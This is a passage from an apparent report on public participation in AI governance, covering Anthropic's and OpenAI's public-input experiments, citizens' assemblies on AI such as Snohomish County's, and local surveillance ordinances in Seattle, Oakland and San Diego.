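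- James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play respondents to an American election survey. The averages were close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied too little, and small changes in the prompt altered the results.
- Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people. When asked to speak as a member of a group, the models often sounded more like outsiders imagining that group, and made its members seem too much alike.

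Newer models may do better than these. But the most accurate method began by interviewing every real person for two hours, so it still required asking them. The errors that Wang and her colleagues found would also do the most damage here. If a city simulates its welfare claimants and gets an outsider's idea of a claimant, the results will repeat the city's own assumptions.

With a perfect simulation, the city could usefully predict that 70% of claimants would accept the fraud score, but it still would not have their consent. A pollster who knows exactly how a district will vote can't appoint its member of parliament, because the winner's authority comes from people actually voting. Claimants who refuse the score can organise, bargain for better terms, or change their minds when the city explains itself badly. A simulated claimant has no consent to withhold and answers only the questions the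 city asks.

Sometimes the best anyone can do is predict what a person wants. Relatives of an unconscious patient have to judge what she would have wanted because she can't tell them. But a city can ask welfare claimants what they want. It could reasonably use simulated claimants to find confusing questions in a survey, as long as it then sends the survey to real ones.

### The charge of participation-washing

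In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) gave an early warning against "participation-washing", in which organisations use the language of participation to cover exploitation or decisions already made. They distinguish three meanings of "participation".

Participation as *work* is the largest category, and most people in it don't know they are taking part. Someone who identifies traffic lights to prove she is human may be labelling images for a company. Participation as *consultation* is a short exchange on a particular project, such as a workshop. Participation as *justice* is a long, mutually beneficial partnership built on trust and frequent contact. Each calls for a different remedy. Projects should ask people who supply work for their consent, offer them an alternative and pay them. Organisers of a consultation have to design it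 for the place and people concerned, and partnerships need time and honesty about who holds what power.

Sloane and colleagues think that the economics of software discourage anything beyond the first kind. A company profits most when it can sell a product built in one place in many others at little extra cost, but it would have to consult people again in each new place. If it consults tenants in Leeds about screening software and then sells the software in Lisbon, the Lisbon tenants have had no say, and asking them would cost as much as asking the tenants in Leeds did. This argument is based on how the industry works, not on measurement, but the later survey of practitioners fits it fairly well.

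*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how participation in government became a means of control in colonial Africa. In the 1920s, British administrators governed through local chiefs and existing customs, and used the chiefs' involvement to make their own rule look legitimate. A French poster from May 1968 expressed the general complaint by conjugating a verb, from "I participate" through "you participate" to "they profit". All seven authors worked or had been interns at Google or DeepMind, so the paper is another case of insiders criticising their own industry.

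Birhane and colleagues' own examples are more hopeful. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online to build machine translation for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas and moved freely between roles. In New Zealand, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. They then kept the recordings from companies that might have used them, and insisted that Māori people build anything made from the data and benefit from it directly. Birhane and colleagues count such refusal as a form of participation.

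The Māori speakers could refuse because they held something the companies needed. Benefit claimants are in a much weaker position, since the city already has their records. The translators had less protection than the Māori speakers, because companies with more computing power could take openly shared data and profit from it.

Birhane and colleagues also argue that participation should not try to replace democracy, where citizens have a right to shape the rules they live under and officials answer to them. A company can't provide that through a workshop, however well it goes. This matters most for decisions backed by force, such as whether the police may use a tool.

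### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to let the public write some of a model's rules. It trained Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of principles the model learned to follow. In its summary of the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company concedes that a small number of developers mostly set the values of AI models and that the public has little chance to contribute.

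Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tries to bring public input into technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes recruiting 1,002 American adults to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. The invitation, quoted in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on one another's statements on a website and could add their own, casting 38,252 votes and contributing 1,127 statements.

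The organisers made many choices. They wrote 21 opening statements as examples and screened out people who had never come across generative AI. They also removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected one proposal, that the AI should report illegal activity, as irrelevant because the model had no means of doing so.

To choose among the rest, the organisers used software to sort participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed, the score would be 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. The organisers set the cut-off at about 0.723 to get 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The statement in the example would therefore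 be left out, even though nearly four in five participants supported it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal article, cautions that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses that objection, since either opinion group could block a statement. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. Blind people, for instance, might be split between the two groups and outvoted in each on their particular needs.

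Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The first showed less bias on tests covering nine social characteristics and did equally well on language and mathematics. The exercise therefore seems to have produced a good set of rules. The organisers also published their data and listed their own subjective decisions, which makes the experiment unusually easy to criticise.

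Participants could change the principles for one experimental model, but they couldn't vote on whether Anthropic should build such models. Anthropic also kept control over what to do with the results. In terms of the four modes, this was inclusion with some collaboration, on a narrow agenda. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose their own four-tier ladder and cite Anthropic's experiment under private, organisation-led participation, one tier above the ordinary consumer.

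Some of the public's work reached a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that it had added a principle on respecting disability rights, drawn from this research. In January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with a long explanation of how Claude should act and why. It is now very hard for anyone outside the company to match a paragraph of that document to a statement that people voted on in 2023.

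### OpenAI's grants for democratic inputs

In 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offered ten grants of $100,000 to outside experimenters under the name Democratic Inputs to AI. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes the aim as funding "innovative democratic processes to govern AI behavior". The page reports a talk by the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, so the same small organisation advised both companies' audiences on how to consult the public.

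The people who took part in the funded experiments had even less power over OpenAI than Anthropic's participants had over Anthropic. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding. The grants paid mainly for methods, such as software for finding agreement among people who disagree, rather than for specific rules that someone could look for in a later document.

OpenAI came closer to sharing a decision in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge possible answers from its models. It compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and changed some passages, but it chose the changes itself. In October 2026 the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. Outsiders would need a record linking the participants' judgements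 to particular passages to trace their influence through that rewrite.

Both companies could defend making the final decision themselves, because they are legally responsible for their products and a thousand Americans have no obvious authority over a chatbot that people use in Nairobi and Seoul. But a company that is free to ignore the public's answers can't fairly describe its rules as the public's choice. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which discusses Anthropic's experiment among others, observes that organisations can use the public's input selectively while keeping control of the agenda.

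### Is two hours better than nothing?

Several practitioners told Delgado and colleagues that critics ask for the impossible. One said they often used "participatory" to mean two hours of participation, and added, "I would argue it's better than nothing." The same practitioner said full participation would mean someone coming to the office and joining every decision, until "they don't have a life to live".

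Consulting people can be worthwhile even when it gives them little power. Two hours with a benefit claimant may be enough to discover that a form asks for a document she can't get. Claimants have jobs and children, and many would rather fix the form than sit on a committee. A researcher who waits until she has the power to offer more may never consult them at all.

Delgado and colleagues call the idea of someone attending every decision a straw man, since nobody had proposed it. They add that participation can be worse than none when it takes people's time and knowledge and gives nothing back, strengthens those who already dominate a community, or uses up the one occasion when officials were willing to listen. They support these warnings with earlier writing on participation and don't measure how often the harms occur.

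The practitioners' reply works best when the team claims no more than the two hours can support. If claimants spend an afternoon improving an appeal form and the city later reports that they helped to design its fraud score, it has turned their help into something close to approval, and they might have been better off not taking part. In *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, Gautam (2024) proposes that teams explore solutions without AI alongside those that use it, before anyone settles on the technology. That need not take much longer than two hours, but it requires someone with the authority to accept the answer.

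If nobody in the room has that authority, the team can at least tell people so before they begin. A claimant who learns that the city has already decided to score her can choose whether to spend her afternoon on the form or on a letter to the council.

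## Can randomly chosen residents decide how AI is used?

Project leaders picked the participants in most of the AI design projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. Organisers of a civic assembly instead draw residents by lottery, much as courts draw jurors, and usually pay them to study a public question, hear witnesses, debate and make recommendations. Small assemblies are often called citizens' juries. The members don't work for the agency or the developer, and few of them have a position to defend. But the people who write the question, invite the witnesses and run the discussion are usually professionals.

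### How an assembly works

| Step | What usually happens | How experts or officials can steer it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The authority and the organisers agree on a remit | By asking how to use a tool and not whether to use it |
| Lottery | Organisers invite thousands of random households, and some people volunteer | By choosing dates and pay that suit some people better than others |
| Balancing | Software draws a group from the volunteers that resembles the population | By choosing which characteristics to match |
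| Evidence | Members hear witnesses and question them | By choosing the witnesses and their topics |
| Discussion | Facilitators lead small groups | By ruling a point off topic |
| Drafting and voting | Members write, edit and vote on proposals | By tidying the wording, or setting the share of votes needed |
| Response | The authority says what it will do | By calling a proposal impractical |

The lottery needs a balancing stage because most people ignore the invitation. Suppose 300 people volunteer, 200 of them graduates, in a county where 40% of adults have a degree. A balanced group of 40 needs 16 graduates and 24 others, so a graduate who volunteers has an 8% chance of a seat and a non-graduate has a 24% chance. The group then has the right share of graduates, but its non-graduates may still be unusually interested in politics or AI. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, therefore also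 balanced its members by how worried they were about climate change.

Choosing the witnesses is probably the easiest way to steer an assembly, even if every witness is honest, since members who know little about a subject depend on what they hear. If an organiser invited four fairness researchers and nobody who wants the tool scrapped, members would have a well-informed discussion of error rates but might not consider whether to use the tool at all. Some organisers guard against this with an advisory group drawn from opposing sides, or by letting members call their own witnesses.

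### Snohomish County's question

Snohomish County, in Washington State, has more than 870,000 residents and already uses some AI tools. Its council voted 3 to 1 in July 2025 to hold an assembly, according to *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in The Herald, the local newspaper. Council members Jared Mead, a Democrat, and Nate Nehring, a Republican, suggested AI as the subject. News reports that summer had described city officials using chatbots for speeches, contracts and replies to residents. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

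The organisers' page, the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, gives the question as "How should your local government use AI?" The League's earlier announcement, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, gave the narrower question of how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". Both versions assume that the county will use AI.

Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, told The Herald that members would start with a blank page and write whatever recommendations they wanted. One member, Hillary Moralez, arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI at all. Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* that she came to understand this was "completely not an option". It isn't clear whether someone told her so or she inferred it from the question. She also said the process had helped her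 understand how other people thought about AI and used it, so resignation wasn't the only reason she changed her mind.

Presenters showed members some of the tools the county already had, including Microsoft's Copilot, Flock surveillance cameras and a system called Cora for 911 calls. One member asked why the members were there, according to *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (Sanford, 2026). The question was fair, because although a county can cancel contracts it has signed, members would have to argue for cancelling a working service, which is harder than objecting to a plan.

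### Forty members or twenty-nine?

Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It then drew a group resembling the county in age, gender, race and geography from those who volunteered. Members received $500 for about 40 hours of work.

Published accounts give the assembly either 40 members or 29. According to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article on the website of the consultancy Barrett and Greene, the organisers selected 40 people, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. The National Civic League nevertheless writes that 40 residents began work in May, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice for an online event in November 2026, gives the same figure. For anything the assembly decided, 29 is the right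 number. Losing 11 of 40 members can also make an assembly less representative, because people who can't give up three weekends are unlikely to be a random selection.

### Three weekends and 35 recommendations

The assembly first met on the weekend of 2 May. The witnesses included technologists from the University of Washington, a law professor, a city council member who also works for Dell, and a former prime minister of Norway who happened to be in town. Another was Al Hleileh, chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company involved in government purchasing. The published accounts name only some of the witnesses, and none of those appeared as a person whom a county tool had watched or scored.

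Hleileh was struck that the members asked whether a system could be wrong about a particular person and not just on average, who would be accountable if an algorithm influenced a decision about a benefit or a risk score, and whether the resident would ever find out. Civic Marketplace sponsored the article that quotes him, so its praise warrants some caution. Still, the members asked much the same questions that welfare claimants and investigated parents have raised elsewhere, even though they were not chosen for belonging to either group.

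On the second weekend, members compared approaches the county might take. They talked in pairs, at small tables and as a full group, so that people who dislike speaking to a crowd would be heard. On 6 and 7 June they edited their proposals and voted anonymously, watching the count on a large screen.

Members voted on more than 50 proposals and approved 35. A proposal needed 80% of the vote to pass, or 24 votes if all 29 members took part. Only one was unanimous. Under it, the county would use AI only if the tool is the best solution, after considering factors such as the scale of the problem, accuracy and accountability. Seven others won more than 95%, so at most one member opposed each. These included auditing systems regularly, on different schedules for riskier and safer ones, and telling residents immediately when they are dealing with AI. When an algorithm's result harms a resident,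 a county employee would have to check it and offer a way to appeal. The assembly also wanted humans always to make the final decision, and a board of technical experts, residents and county employees to provide oversight.

Two of these recommendations come close to forbidding a use. The rule about final decisions would stop the county from letting software decide a benefit claim on its own. The unanimous recommendation could lead the county to reject a tool, but it leaves the comparison with other solutions to officials. None of the recommendations quoted in the published accounts names a tool the county must give up. Members disagreed about whether the county should be allowed to replace existing employees with AI.

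Youngblood thought the recommendations were easy to carry out, and contrasted them with proposals like "banning all data centers". Later that June, the council paused data-centre development for at least six months, as Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*. There is no sign that the assembly prompted the pause. One member, Jessica Rhodes, had complained that the organisers were dismissive when people raised environmental concerns and kept steering them back to the subject. Youngblood replied that the assembly had a specific question to answer for the council. Her reply was reasonable, since a group with 40 hours can't study everything. But the council was freer to reject part of the AI industry than the residents advising it were.

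### What the council has done since July

The council received the final report on 8 July, according to *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for direct democracy. Richmond (2026) covered the council's recognition a few days later in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. Mehr Demokratie also reports that the council had agreed before the assembly began to receive the recommendations formally and respond to them. The Herald expected the council to say in its response which recommendations it would carry out and why.

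Mead doubted that his colleagues could adopt every recommendation, but said he would be disappointed if they filed the report away. He also thought that most elected officials, himself included, had little idea how government uses AI, so the assembly may have helped the council simply by learning more than council members knew. New America's notice for its November event, where Mead and Nehring were due to speak, mentions the 35 recommendations but no action by the council. The council does not appear to have adopted any of them so far.

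An evaluation by the Federation for Innovation in Democracy, which specialises in assemblies, should give a fuller picture. But the federation also advised on the assembly's design, so it will partly be judging its own advice.

### Assemblies in Britain and Belgium

Other governments are trying the format too. In September 2026, 40 Utah residents discussed AI policy at a citizens' assembly. The headline of KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026) quotes the advice "Learn from experts, not from lobbyists", so randomly chosen people don't necessarily want to exclude experts. Some older assemblies have had more time to produce results, and they differ considerably in what they allowed their members to say.

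In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, recruited 50 people for its Citizens' Biometrics Council. It asked them what is and isn't acceptable in the use of technologies that identify or classify people by their bodies, such as face recognition. Members could call a use unacceptable, but their 30 recommendations, published in March 2021, mostly concerned the conditions for using biometrics: stronger laws, an independent oversight body, and minimum standards for design and use.

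The Council's recommendations were not binding, and British police went on to use live face recognition more widely. In December 2025, nearly five years after the Council reported, the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework for the technology. The Council had asked for something similar, but so had lawyers, regulators and campaigners. Court cases had added to the pressure, so it is impossible to measure how much the Council contributed.

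*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two British citizens' juries, held in 2019, that had a much narrower task. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. Jurors chose among three imaginary AI systems for each of four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to transplant patients, screening job applicants, and deciding which offenders to send to a rehabilitation programme. The first system was 75% accurate and fully explained its decisions, the second was 85% accurate and partly explained them, and the third was 95% accurate and gave no explanation.

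In the two medical cases, jurors favoured accuracy over explanations. In hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because explanations help rejected applicants do better next time and help people notice bias. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the public may care less about explanations in medicine than professionals often assume. An ethicist who demanded explainable medical AI on patients' behalf could therefore have been asking for something most patients would give up for greater accuracy.

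The jurors could not choose to do without AI, and the organisers had also decided that better explanations would reduce accuracy. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in the same year that models people can understand are often just as accurate when they work from ordinary records, such as a defendant's age and past convictions. If she is right, the jurors were weighing a sacrifice that courts may not need to make, and they would not have learned this in five days of discussion unless a witness raised it. Running two juries helps to show whether the result depended on the particular jurors, but not whether it depended on the materials, because both juries used the same ones.

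These juries had perhaps the clearest practical effect of the group. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped commission them and drew on the results in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions. The guidance tells organisations to consider the context when deciding what to explain.

Belgium held a national panel of sixty randomly chosen residents in early 2024, while it chaired meetings of the EU's governments. The residents spent three weekends discussing the role AI should have in the EU, and they could object to particular uses. They delivered their advice in April, but the European Parliament had already voted for the AI Act on 13 March, so the EU's main decisions about which uses to ban were almost final.

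| Assembly | Could members reject the technology? | Did the result bind anyone? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County | They could propose limits, but the question assumed some use | No | The council received the report and has adopted nothing so far, as far as is known |
| Citizens' Biometrics Council | Yes | No | It added to calls for a law, while police use grew |
| Explanation juries | No | No | The regulator used the results in guidance |
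| Belgian panel | They could object to particular uses | No | It gave advice after Parliament had passed the AI Act |

The narrowest question seems to have had the most traceable effect. This may be because a regulator already planning to write guidance can easily use an answer about explanations, whereas acting on an answer about whether police should scan faces requires a government to change its policy. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but an organiser who wants to show results has a reason to ask a narrow question.

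### When the lottery outnumbers the people affected

Randomly chosen residents represent the general public, but they may not represent the people a tool targets very well. Amsterdam has roughly 35,000 welfare recipients among some 930,000 residents, just under 4%. An assembly of 40 drawn at random from the whole city would include one or two recipients on average. It would have about a one in five chance of including none, and a better than even chance of including at most one. The other members might never have worried about losing their rent money because of an investigation.

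How well a lottery represents the people affected by an AI tool depends on the tool. Chouldechova cites an estimate that more than a third of American children experience a child welfare investigation, so a lottery for an assembly on child welfare scores would probably seat several parents who had been through one. Chatbots that answer a county's emails affect anyone who writes in. A lottery works worst for tools such as fraud scores and gang databases, which mainly affect a small group that the majority may distrust.

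A high voting threshold can protect a minority or make its position worse, because it favours whatever the government is already doing. Under Snohomish's 80% rule, six of the 29 members could block any proposal, so six claimants could have stopped the assembly from endorsing a fraud score. But if the county were already using the score, blocking proposals would leave it in place. To recommend ending it, the six would need 18 more votes, and any six others who liked the score could stop them.

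Giving an assembly more authority does not solve this problem. In Lexington, Kentucky, residents will vote on an assembly's proposals if the city council agrees to them, according to WEKU's *Lexington civic assembly finalizes resolutions after month-long process* (2026). A vote would involve more people, but welfare claimants would be as outnumbered there as in the assembly, and most voters would not have spent three weekends listening to witnesses.

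The general public also has a legitimate interest in these tools, because taxpayers fund welfare and victims of crime have a stake in bail decisions. An assembly made up only of claimants would represent the city as poorly as one with no claimants.

### More seats, separate meetings and other remedies

The most direct remedy is oversampling, or giving a group more seats than its share of the population. British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform did this on a small scale in 2004. Its lottery had produced no Aboriginal members, so the organisers added two, for a total of 160. Two people can describe an experience that the others lack, but they can't block a vote. For Amsterdam's claimants, six of 29 seats would be more than five times their share of the population. Snohomish's hand-delivered letters were a milder measure that widened the pool of volunteers without reserving any seats.

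A laboratory experiment suggests that a few extra seats may not be enough. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) assigned people to 94 groups of five to discuss how to redistribute income, varying the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Under majority rule, women who were outnumbered spoke much less than men, and the gap closed only when women had most of the seats. Under unanimous rule, the gap disappeared even with few women, so the voting rule can matter as much as the number of seats. But the groups were small and met briefly without facilitators, and women's position among men may differ from that of welfare claimants among people with jobs.

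Organisers can also let affected people meet on their own first. The Ada Lovelace Institute held separate workshops, alongside its main Council, for people from minority ethnic groups, disabled people and LGBTQI people. Like-minded people may push one another to extremes in such meetings. Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond (2009) studied a forum on public internet access in California that drew its members from disadvantaged groups, and found that they learned about the subject, considered a range of views and persuaded outsiders to take their recommendations seriously. This result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because it comes from one forum on a topic that provokes less anger than welfare fraud.

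Neither of these studies tested an assembly on AI, and the remedies also have problems. To reserve seats for claimants, organisers have to find out who claims benefits, which many people would rather not tell strangers or the city that pays them. Someone also has to decide who counts as affected: current claimants, people whose applications failed, or those who never applied because they feared an investigation. The claimants who volunteer may also be the most confident and secure, which is the problem Táíwò raised about who gets into the room.

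A modest improvement would be to report the claimants' votes separately as well as the total. Suppose an assembly with six claimants among its 29 members approved a fraud score by 24 votes to five. The total would show overwhelming support, but the separate count might show that five of the six claimants had voted against it. The council would then know that most of the members subject to the score had rejected it after being given the same evidence as everyone else. With anonymous voting and so few claimants, the organisers would have to take care that nobody could work out how an individual had voted.

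## Which laws and agreements let non-experts refuse a tool?

The assemblies in Snohomish County, Britain and Belgium could advise against a tool, but officials were free to ignore them. Other arrangements give non-experts the power to refuse a tool through a council vote, a referendum, a contract or control of data that a company wants. We can compare these arrangements by who holds the power, when it applies, whether it binds anyone, and how often people have used it to refuse. The people who hold the power are not always the people affected. For example, a city council acts for all its residents, including those who welcome police surveillance of other people.

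### A council vote before the purchase

American police departments often treat buying surveillance equipment as an internal matter, and some sellers make them sign nondisclosure agreements. Since 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, has campaigned for local laws to change this. Under the model bill from the ACLU (2024), a city agency has to give public notice, go through a hearing and get the council's approval before it seeks money for a surveillance technology, acquires it or uses it. The rule covers loans, donations and federal grants, so police can't avoid the vote by getting equipment free. The ACLU counts 24 places with such laws, where more than 18 million people live.

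A local surveillance law may go unused after it passes. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, found active oversight in seven of the fourteen places and no activity in four, most of them small. Two laws were too new to judge, and public documents did not show clearly whether Nashville had active oversight. In New York, the council could only require the police to report their tools. The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing* found that only four of the laws it compared covered every department without exempting certain police technologies and investigations.

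Some cities never passed such a law. Lawfare describes objections from the mayors of St. Louis, Hartford and Northampton, all of whom could veto a bill. In 2019 the St. Louis mayor's office surprised the sponsors of a surveillance bill by proposing its own executive order, which kept responsibility with the mayor.

### Seattle's cameras

In Seattle, the city council must approve a "surveillance impact report" on each tool, and only its vote binds the police. Under the rules set out in the city's ordinance on police crime-centre software, a Community Surveillance Working Group must also review the report, and the city's chief technology officer must respond to the group's recommendations.

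The working group did not support any pilot of police street cameras or of the software that combines their feeds, but the council approved the pilot in autumn 2024, according to The Urbanist. West Seattle Blog's *City Council votes to expand surveillance-camera network for SPD's Real-Time Crime Center* (2025) reports that the council voted to expand the network in September 2025, with two members opposed, after more than 100 people spoke, almost all of them against it. Many of the speakers objected more to how the images might be used than to the cameras.

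Katie Wilson, who became mayor in January 2026, paused the expansion, and the Policing Project at New York University carried out a civil rights audit. The audit found "thin" evidence that such cameras help the police prevent or solve crimes. The police department had reported that its crime centre assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and helped to close ten, but it counted any action by an analyst as assistance, such as checking one camera, even if it turned up nothing useful.

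Wilson decided on 10 November 2026 to go ahead with the cameras. She told reporters that staff and officers had convinced her they were useful, although nobody had run a controlled experiment. She adopted several of the audit's safeguards but left out the most ambitious one, a warrant requirement for tracing a person's past movements through stored footage, as Barnett (2026) notes in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle*. KIRO 7's *Seattle residents express concerns over CCTV rollout* (2026) reports that days later the council was considering a bill to restrict the rollout, and that Wilson had reversed a campaign position.

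Seattle's experts were more sceptical than the mayor, and she overruled them on the evidence, so they did not take the decision away from anyone. But their list of safeguards gave her a way to answer critics while going ahead, much as Amsterdam's developers answered the welfare panel by removing variables from their model.

### Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of a protest against the Domain Awareness Center, a citywide surveillance hub that city staff had spent years planning, mostly out of public view. When the plan reached a public hearing, the outcry forced the council to scale it back drastically. The city then set up the commission, and a later surveillance ordinance requires agencies to seek its advice before they go to the council.

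It is debatable whether the commissioners are non-experts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes them as volunteers from the community with a demonstrated interest in privacy. An advocates' fact sheet, *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), recommends a commission like Oakland's because it would consist of "subject matter experts". Both descriptions could be true, since a volunteer who has read dozens of police policies has probably become something of an expert, as the AIDS activists did.

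In autumn 2025 the police asked for a new contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras photograph passing cars and read their licence plates. The commission voted 4–2 to reject the plan, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025), and a council committee then declined to advance it. That same week the commission's former chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city over how the police department handled its camera data, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025).

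The refusal lasted about a month. In December the full council voted 7–1 to approve a two-year contract worth roughly $2 million, according to Particle News' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License Plate Camera Network*. The commission had opposed using the system, and the council responded by adding conditions, including quarterly independent audits and a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities. Two commissioners had already resigned in frustration, as Hoodline (2025) reports. The police credited the cameras with helping to make arrests and pointed to a 42% fall in vehicle thefts, although thefts can fall for many other reasons.

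The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission doesn't oppose everything the police bring to it. Its draft minutes from April 2026 record a motion to send a police report to the council with a favourable recommendation, on the grounds that the tool's benefits outweighed its costs (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026).

### San Diego approves 54 tools, then removes two

San Diego agreed in 2016 to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article reposted by PANA, a local refugee organisation. After protests, the city turned the network off in 2020. In 2022 it passed the TRUST surveillance ordinance, under which a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board reviews each tool before the council votes.

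In its first big test, in 2023, the board advised the council to reject the police policy on licence-plate readers, according to DSA San Diego, a socialist group that had campaigned for the ordinance. The council still approved plate readers and cameras on 500 streetlights that August, as Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) reports.

City officials found the ordinance hard to carry out. By early 2024 only the streetlight system had completed the process, which took eight months, according to The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024). At that rate, reviewing the police department's 54 technologies one after another would have taken 36 years. Advocates blamed the city, which had not produced a full list of its tools or filled a long-vacant seat on the board.

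The council loosened the law twice. An amendment in August 2023 extended the deadline for approving tools already in use from one year to four, according to the City of San Diego's *O-21762*. In 2024 the council exempted security cameras at public facilities, a police database that US border officials can access, and city staff on federal task forces. Courthouse News describes these changes as "sizable".

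In November 2025 the board reviewed the plate readers again. Its memo, *PAB Review and Recommendation* (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2025), advises the council to approve the technology on condition that the police revise their annual report on it. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) presents the advice as stricter, a call to stop using the readers unless the police adopted dozens of changes. The police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations.

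On 9 December the council approved all 54 technologies, 52 of them unanimously. The "smart streetlights" passed 6–2 and the plate readers 5–3 after hundreds of people had spoken, most of them opposed, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). The following spring the board learned that the police had a contract for Nova, another Flock product, which nobody had shown the board. Its chair, Tim Blood, asked for a formal role in deciding what counts as surveillance, as Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) reports. The request is sensible because the board can't review a tool that the police have decided the law doesn't cover.

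On 16 November 2026, the San Diego City Council voted 7–0 to end the Flock contract. Several members had changed their minds at around the time the city learned that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim (NBC 7 San Diego, *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract*, 2026). The decision covers both the plate readers and the smart streetlights (Hindmon and Rusch, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, 2026). The mayor can veto such a decision, as Bowen noted when a committee backed it in October (*City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*, 2026), but seven votes are one more than the council needs to override him.

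### Why councils so rarely refuse

The fact sheet on California's ordinances has the best available count, though it stops in January 2022. By then, councils under seven local laws had permanently rejected one proposal out of roughly 190. That total counts more than 130 kinds of technology covered by Santa Clara County's policies and an average of about ten policies in each of the other six places. Councils had sent several other proposals back for more work, but had never ordered an agency to stop using equipment it already had.

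Advocates wrote the sheet to persuade Portland, Oregon, to adopt a similar law, so they had a reason to reassure officials that it would cause little trouble. The police chief of Davis, one of their witnesses, said the council had approved most of what his department asked for. A parking manager in Oakland said the commission's endorsement helped his proposals "sail through the City Council with unanimous votes".

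A low refusal rate may mean that officials approve whatever the police propose, or that the process works before the vote because the police drop proposals they expect to lose or accept changes in advance. According to the fact sheet, most policies did go through several amendments before approval. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of the tools that departments considered buying but didn't propose, and no city seems to keep one.

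The plate-reader contracts allow a rough comparison of places with and without such laws. NBC News found that eight cities had paused or cancelled Flock contracts between the summer of 2025 and 1 November, while the company said it had signed 800 that year. More cities followed, including Mountain View, California, where the police found that Flock had switched on a nationwide search setting that let federal agencies see the city's data. A second setting had let more than 250 California agencies run about 600,000 unauthorised searches. The police chief shut off all 30 cameras, and the council unanimously ended the contract in February 2026, according to papers published by the City of Berkeley (2026).

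Some opponents of police surveillance think these ordinances do harm. The Vice opinion piece *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished* argues that the ordinances are easy victories because they leave police power alone, and that they draw effort away from real change. It also says ACLU lawyers worked with the Los Angeles police on a prototype of the ordinance in 2015 without consulting the people whom surveillance had harmed. If so, civil rights lawyers displaced a community while writing a law meant to give communities control. Southerland (2023), in *The Master's Tools and a Mission*, also wants to abolish police surveillance and agrees that the laws have significant shortcomings. He would still use them, but would amend them to shift power to the people affected. San Diego's record gives him some support. The council removed the cameras in 2026 by changing an earlier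 vote, which had taken place partly because the ordinance required it.

### Putting the question to voters

Voters in Portland, Maine, passed a referendum on face recognition in November 2020. The city council had banned city departments from using the technology that August, but campaigners wanted a stricter law. Residents can now sue if the city breaks the ban. Because voters had initiated the law, city rules also barred the council from amending it for five years without their approval. The city was not known to be using face recognition at the time, so no department lost a tool it relied on.

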